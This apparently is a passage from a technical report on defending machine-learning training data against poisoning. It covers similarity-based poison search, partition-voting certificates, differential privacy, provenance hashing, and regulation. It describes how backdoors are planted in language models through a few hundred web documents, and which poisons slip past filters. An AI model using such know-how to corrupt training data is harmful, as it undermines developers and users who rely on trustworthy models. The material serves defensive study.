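Adding 3 per cent of poison raised the test error of a linear SVM from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron, a collection of emails used to test spam filters, and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB film reviews. The effect depended heavily on the dataset. One of the three attacks raised the error on pictures of dogs and fish from 1 to 8 per cent but barely changed it on handwritten ones and sevens. Earlier work had proved that the two mean-based filters protect those digits against small amounts of poison.

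These results apply to linear models and to an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The poison also only had to fool automatic filters, so a poisoned "email" could be a list of word counts that no real message would produce. None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so filtering is worthwhile against an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. For language models, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that their poison survived 11 defences applied to the data, mostly in tests where the whole dataset was poisoned.

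### Searching from known poison

A developer who has already found some poison can look for more like it. *SAGE*, a method published in October 2026, starts with a handful of training images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. A neural network trained on a separate collection of pictures turns each image into a list of features. The method then gives every other training image x a score:

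score(x) = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(τ · similarity of x and j)

The sums run over the verified images j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how much the closest matches count. The method removes any image that scores at least 0.5.

In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the verified set had 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. The method found, on average, at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every test with feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient alignment. It removed between 769 and 995 images, of which 35 to 51 per cent were clean. The table compares four defences against gradient alignment with pixel changes of up to 16.

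| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images found | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.86% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.86% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.07% |
| META-SIFT | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.52% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.94% |

Filtering alone can't easily explain some of these figures. Deep k-NN left about 460 poisoned images in the training set, nearly as many as Xu and colleagues used in their successful attacks, yet the success rate fell from 95 to 10 per cent. Accuracy also fell by almost five percentage points, although Deep k-NN removed fewer than one image in 200. The researchers may have trained the defended models differently from the undefended ones, in which case the filters were only partly responsible for stopping the attack. The number of poisoned images found doesn't depend on how the final model is trained,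 so it is better evidence for SAGE.

The method did less well in other tests. Four clean-label backdoors that had worked on 90 to 94 per cent of images with the trigger still worked on 13 to 46 per cent after cleaning. On TinyImageNet the method found only about half of the poison, though the number of successful attacks fell from six in 20 runs to two.

Someone also has to find the first two poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, a random sample of 200 images contains two on average, and the inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study missed most poison of this kind. The method is therefore most useful after an investigation has found some poison. The researchers haven't tested it against an attacker who responds by making the poisoned images less alike, or with a poisoned image among the verified clean examples, a mistake that ruined several other defences.

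### Voting among separate models

Some defences limit what a given number of poisoned records can do, without trying to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data among many models, which then vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to one model based only on the record's content. For pictures, the rule can be to add up the pixel values, divide by the number of models and use the remainder to choose the model. An attacker who adds a record therefore can't change where the other records go.

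Suppose 50 models vote on a file, with 35 voting "malicious" and 15 "harmless". Adding or deleting one training record affects only one model, so it changes at most one vote. After nine such changes, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and the answer is still "malicious". Ten changes can produce a 25 to 25 tie, and the attacker wins if the rule for ties favours "harmless".

In general, the answer is safe against

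r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

added or deleted records. Here n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the new version may go to a different model. The guarantee of nine changes therefore covers only four altered records.

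The developer can calculate r from data that may already contain poison. If the attacker made at most r changes, the clean data are within r changes of the poisoned data, so training on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the guarantee is only that the poison didn't change it. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool the models without any poison.

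The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The third column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct, guaranteed answer.

| Data | Models | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
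| German road signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | – | 44.52% |

On CIFAR-10, each of the 50 models was trained on about 1,000 images and was right 56 per cent of the time on its own. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a single network trained on all the data was about 95 per cent accurate, but it had a newer design, so voting doesn't explain the whole gap. Adding more models weakened the guarantee on this dataset because their answers differed more often. With 1,000 models, fewer than half of the answers were correct.

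Training several separate models can take less time than training one large network if the separate models are narrower. Wang and Feizi trained 16 narrower networks on small versions of the ImageNet pictures in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network, but classifying 50,000 pictures took about six to eight times as long.

### Why 250 documents are too many

A vote among models can guarantee an answer against at most half as many changes to the training data as there are models. Souly and colleagues inserted a backdoor with 250 documents, so withstanding their attack would take at least 500 models that all gave the same answer. They trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Split among 500 models, that is 520 million tokens each, less than a tenth of what they used for their smallest model. Models trained on so little data would write poorly and often disagree, and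 the disagreement would weaken the guarantee further.

A better method is unlikely to remove this limit entirely. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible protection. That factor could be large, which leaves room for improvement.

Voting can work better in practice than its guarantee suggests, because real attackers rarely place their poison in the most damaging way. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker manipulated 10 per cent of the preference data used to train a language model with about a billion parameters. The attack succeeded in 9 to 47 per cent of cases against a single model, depending on the topic and the sampling settings, and in 0 to 3 per cent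 against a vote among 20 models.

The guarantees are also much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the pictures without using labels, and use only its own share of the labels for the last step. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the predictions for half of the test images against 392 flipped labels, with an accuracy of 89.02 per cent. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) accounts for how hard each model is to mislead, rather than assuming that one false label always changes a vote. It reports stronger guarantees with far fewer models when the models are robust.

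### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Developers mainly use it to stop a model from revealing personal data. The training procedure adds random noise so that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record,

P(training on D′ gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D gives a model in S)

S can be any set of possible models, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. If S is the set of models that do what an attacker wants, the inequality limits how much changing one record can raise the attacker's chance of success. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply it once for each changed record, so k changed records can raise that chance by a factor of at most e^(kε).

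Suppose that training on clean data would produce the behaviour the attacker wants once in 1,000 runs, and that ε is 0.1. Ten poisoned records can raise this to at most 2.7 in 1,000. To make success certain, the attacker needs at least 70 records, since ln(1,000)/0.1 is 69.1. With 250 records, the guarantee allows the probability to rise by a factor of about 72 billion, so it no longer limits the attacker. An ε of 0.01 would keep that factor down to 12, but it would require much more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. With an ε of 1, the guarantee stops limiting the attacker at seven records.

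This bound is also pessimistic. Ma and colleagues' attacks did less damage than the bound allows, though better attacks might do more. Hong and colleagues tested a common form of private training, which limits the size of each example's gradient and then adds noise. It halved the damage from random label flips and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned image. It did little against one strong untargeted attack, which Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic. Private training helped even with so little noise that the privacy guarantee was meaningless, so much of the benefit probably came from limiting the gradients.

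*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security and language models, recommends differential privacy alongside data validation and provenance checks, but calls preventing poisoning in large language model pipelines an open challenge.

### Checking where data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed them since. The basic tool for tracking it is the hash, the short fingerprint that Carlini and colleagues proposed for pictures in web datasets. A developer who keeps a list of the hashes of all training files can detect later edits and missing files.

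An attacker who can replace a file may be able to replace its hash too. To guard against this, the publisher of a dataset can sign the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Inside the organisation, access control limits who can add, relabel or delete records, and a log of every change helps an investigator trace the damage. Requiring two people to approve each change would stop a single corrupt employee.

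Hashes are less useful for sources that are supposed to change, such as Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues suggested delayed snapshots, which suit Wikipedia better but do not help when the attacker owns the website.

A hash can reveal whether a record has changed, but not whether it was correct when it was hashed. Suppose a developer downloads a harmless app that VirusTotal's scanners have flagged because of Lan and colleagues' label spoofing. The developer stores the app with the label "malware" and hashes the two together. Every later check succeeds because nobody has changed the record. If an analyst then corrects the label, the hash no longer matches, and the correction looks like tampering.

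Provenance records help once somebody discovers a false label. The developer can look up all the files from the same uploader, remove them and retrain the model. Without such records, the developer would have to search the whole collection.

### Official guidance and law

Government guidance relies heavily on provenance. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint advice from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies released it on 22 May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The guidance covers risks from data suppliers, maliciously modified data and data drift, which is gradual change in the data a system receives. Its main recommendations include digital signatures for trusted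 revisions, provenance tracking and secure infrastructure, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025).

The guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

The European Union's AI Act will make some protection compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article doesn't set a poisoning rate that a system must withstand.

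This duty does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

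### Matching the defence to the attack

A developer can choose defences based on how an attacker could reach the data. Access control and signatures are a sensible start for any stored dataset because they don't reduce the model's accuracy. However, they don't help against an outsider who contributes poisoned data through the normal route. For attacks on a group, Jagielski and colleagues' impossibility result means the developer may need trusted examples from outside the training data.

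| Attack and entry route | Most useful defence | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An insider edits or deletes stored records | Access control, change logs, signed lists of hashes | Changes by someone who controls the signing key |
| Someone buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures | Hashes from the first download | Pictures already poisoned at that time |
| A vandal edits an encyclopedia just before a snapshot | A delay, followed by editors' corrections | False edits that no editor notices |
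| Users send many false reports or junk messages | Limits on each user, outlier filters, RONI | Poison spread over many accounts and built to pass the filters |
| An outside service supplies false labels | A second, independent source of labels; voting on labels | Files that mislead both sources |
| A few clean-label examples target one input | Voting; a search for similar examples if some poison is known | More poison than the guarantee covers, or very varied poison |
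| Mislabelled examples target a group | Trusted test examples from that group | Attacks on groups nobody thought to test |
| Planted web text adds a backdoor to a language model | Source checks and filtering, then tests of the finished model | A few hundred ordinary-looking documents with an unknown trigger |
| A staged scene or false sensor reading enters the data | An independent measurement of the same thing | An attacker who controls both measurements |
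| Deletion requests uncover hidden poison | A comparison of predictions before and after each batch | A change to one input that nobody tests |
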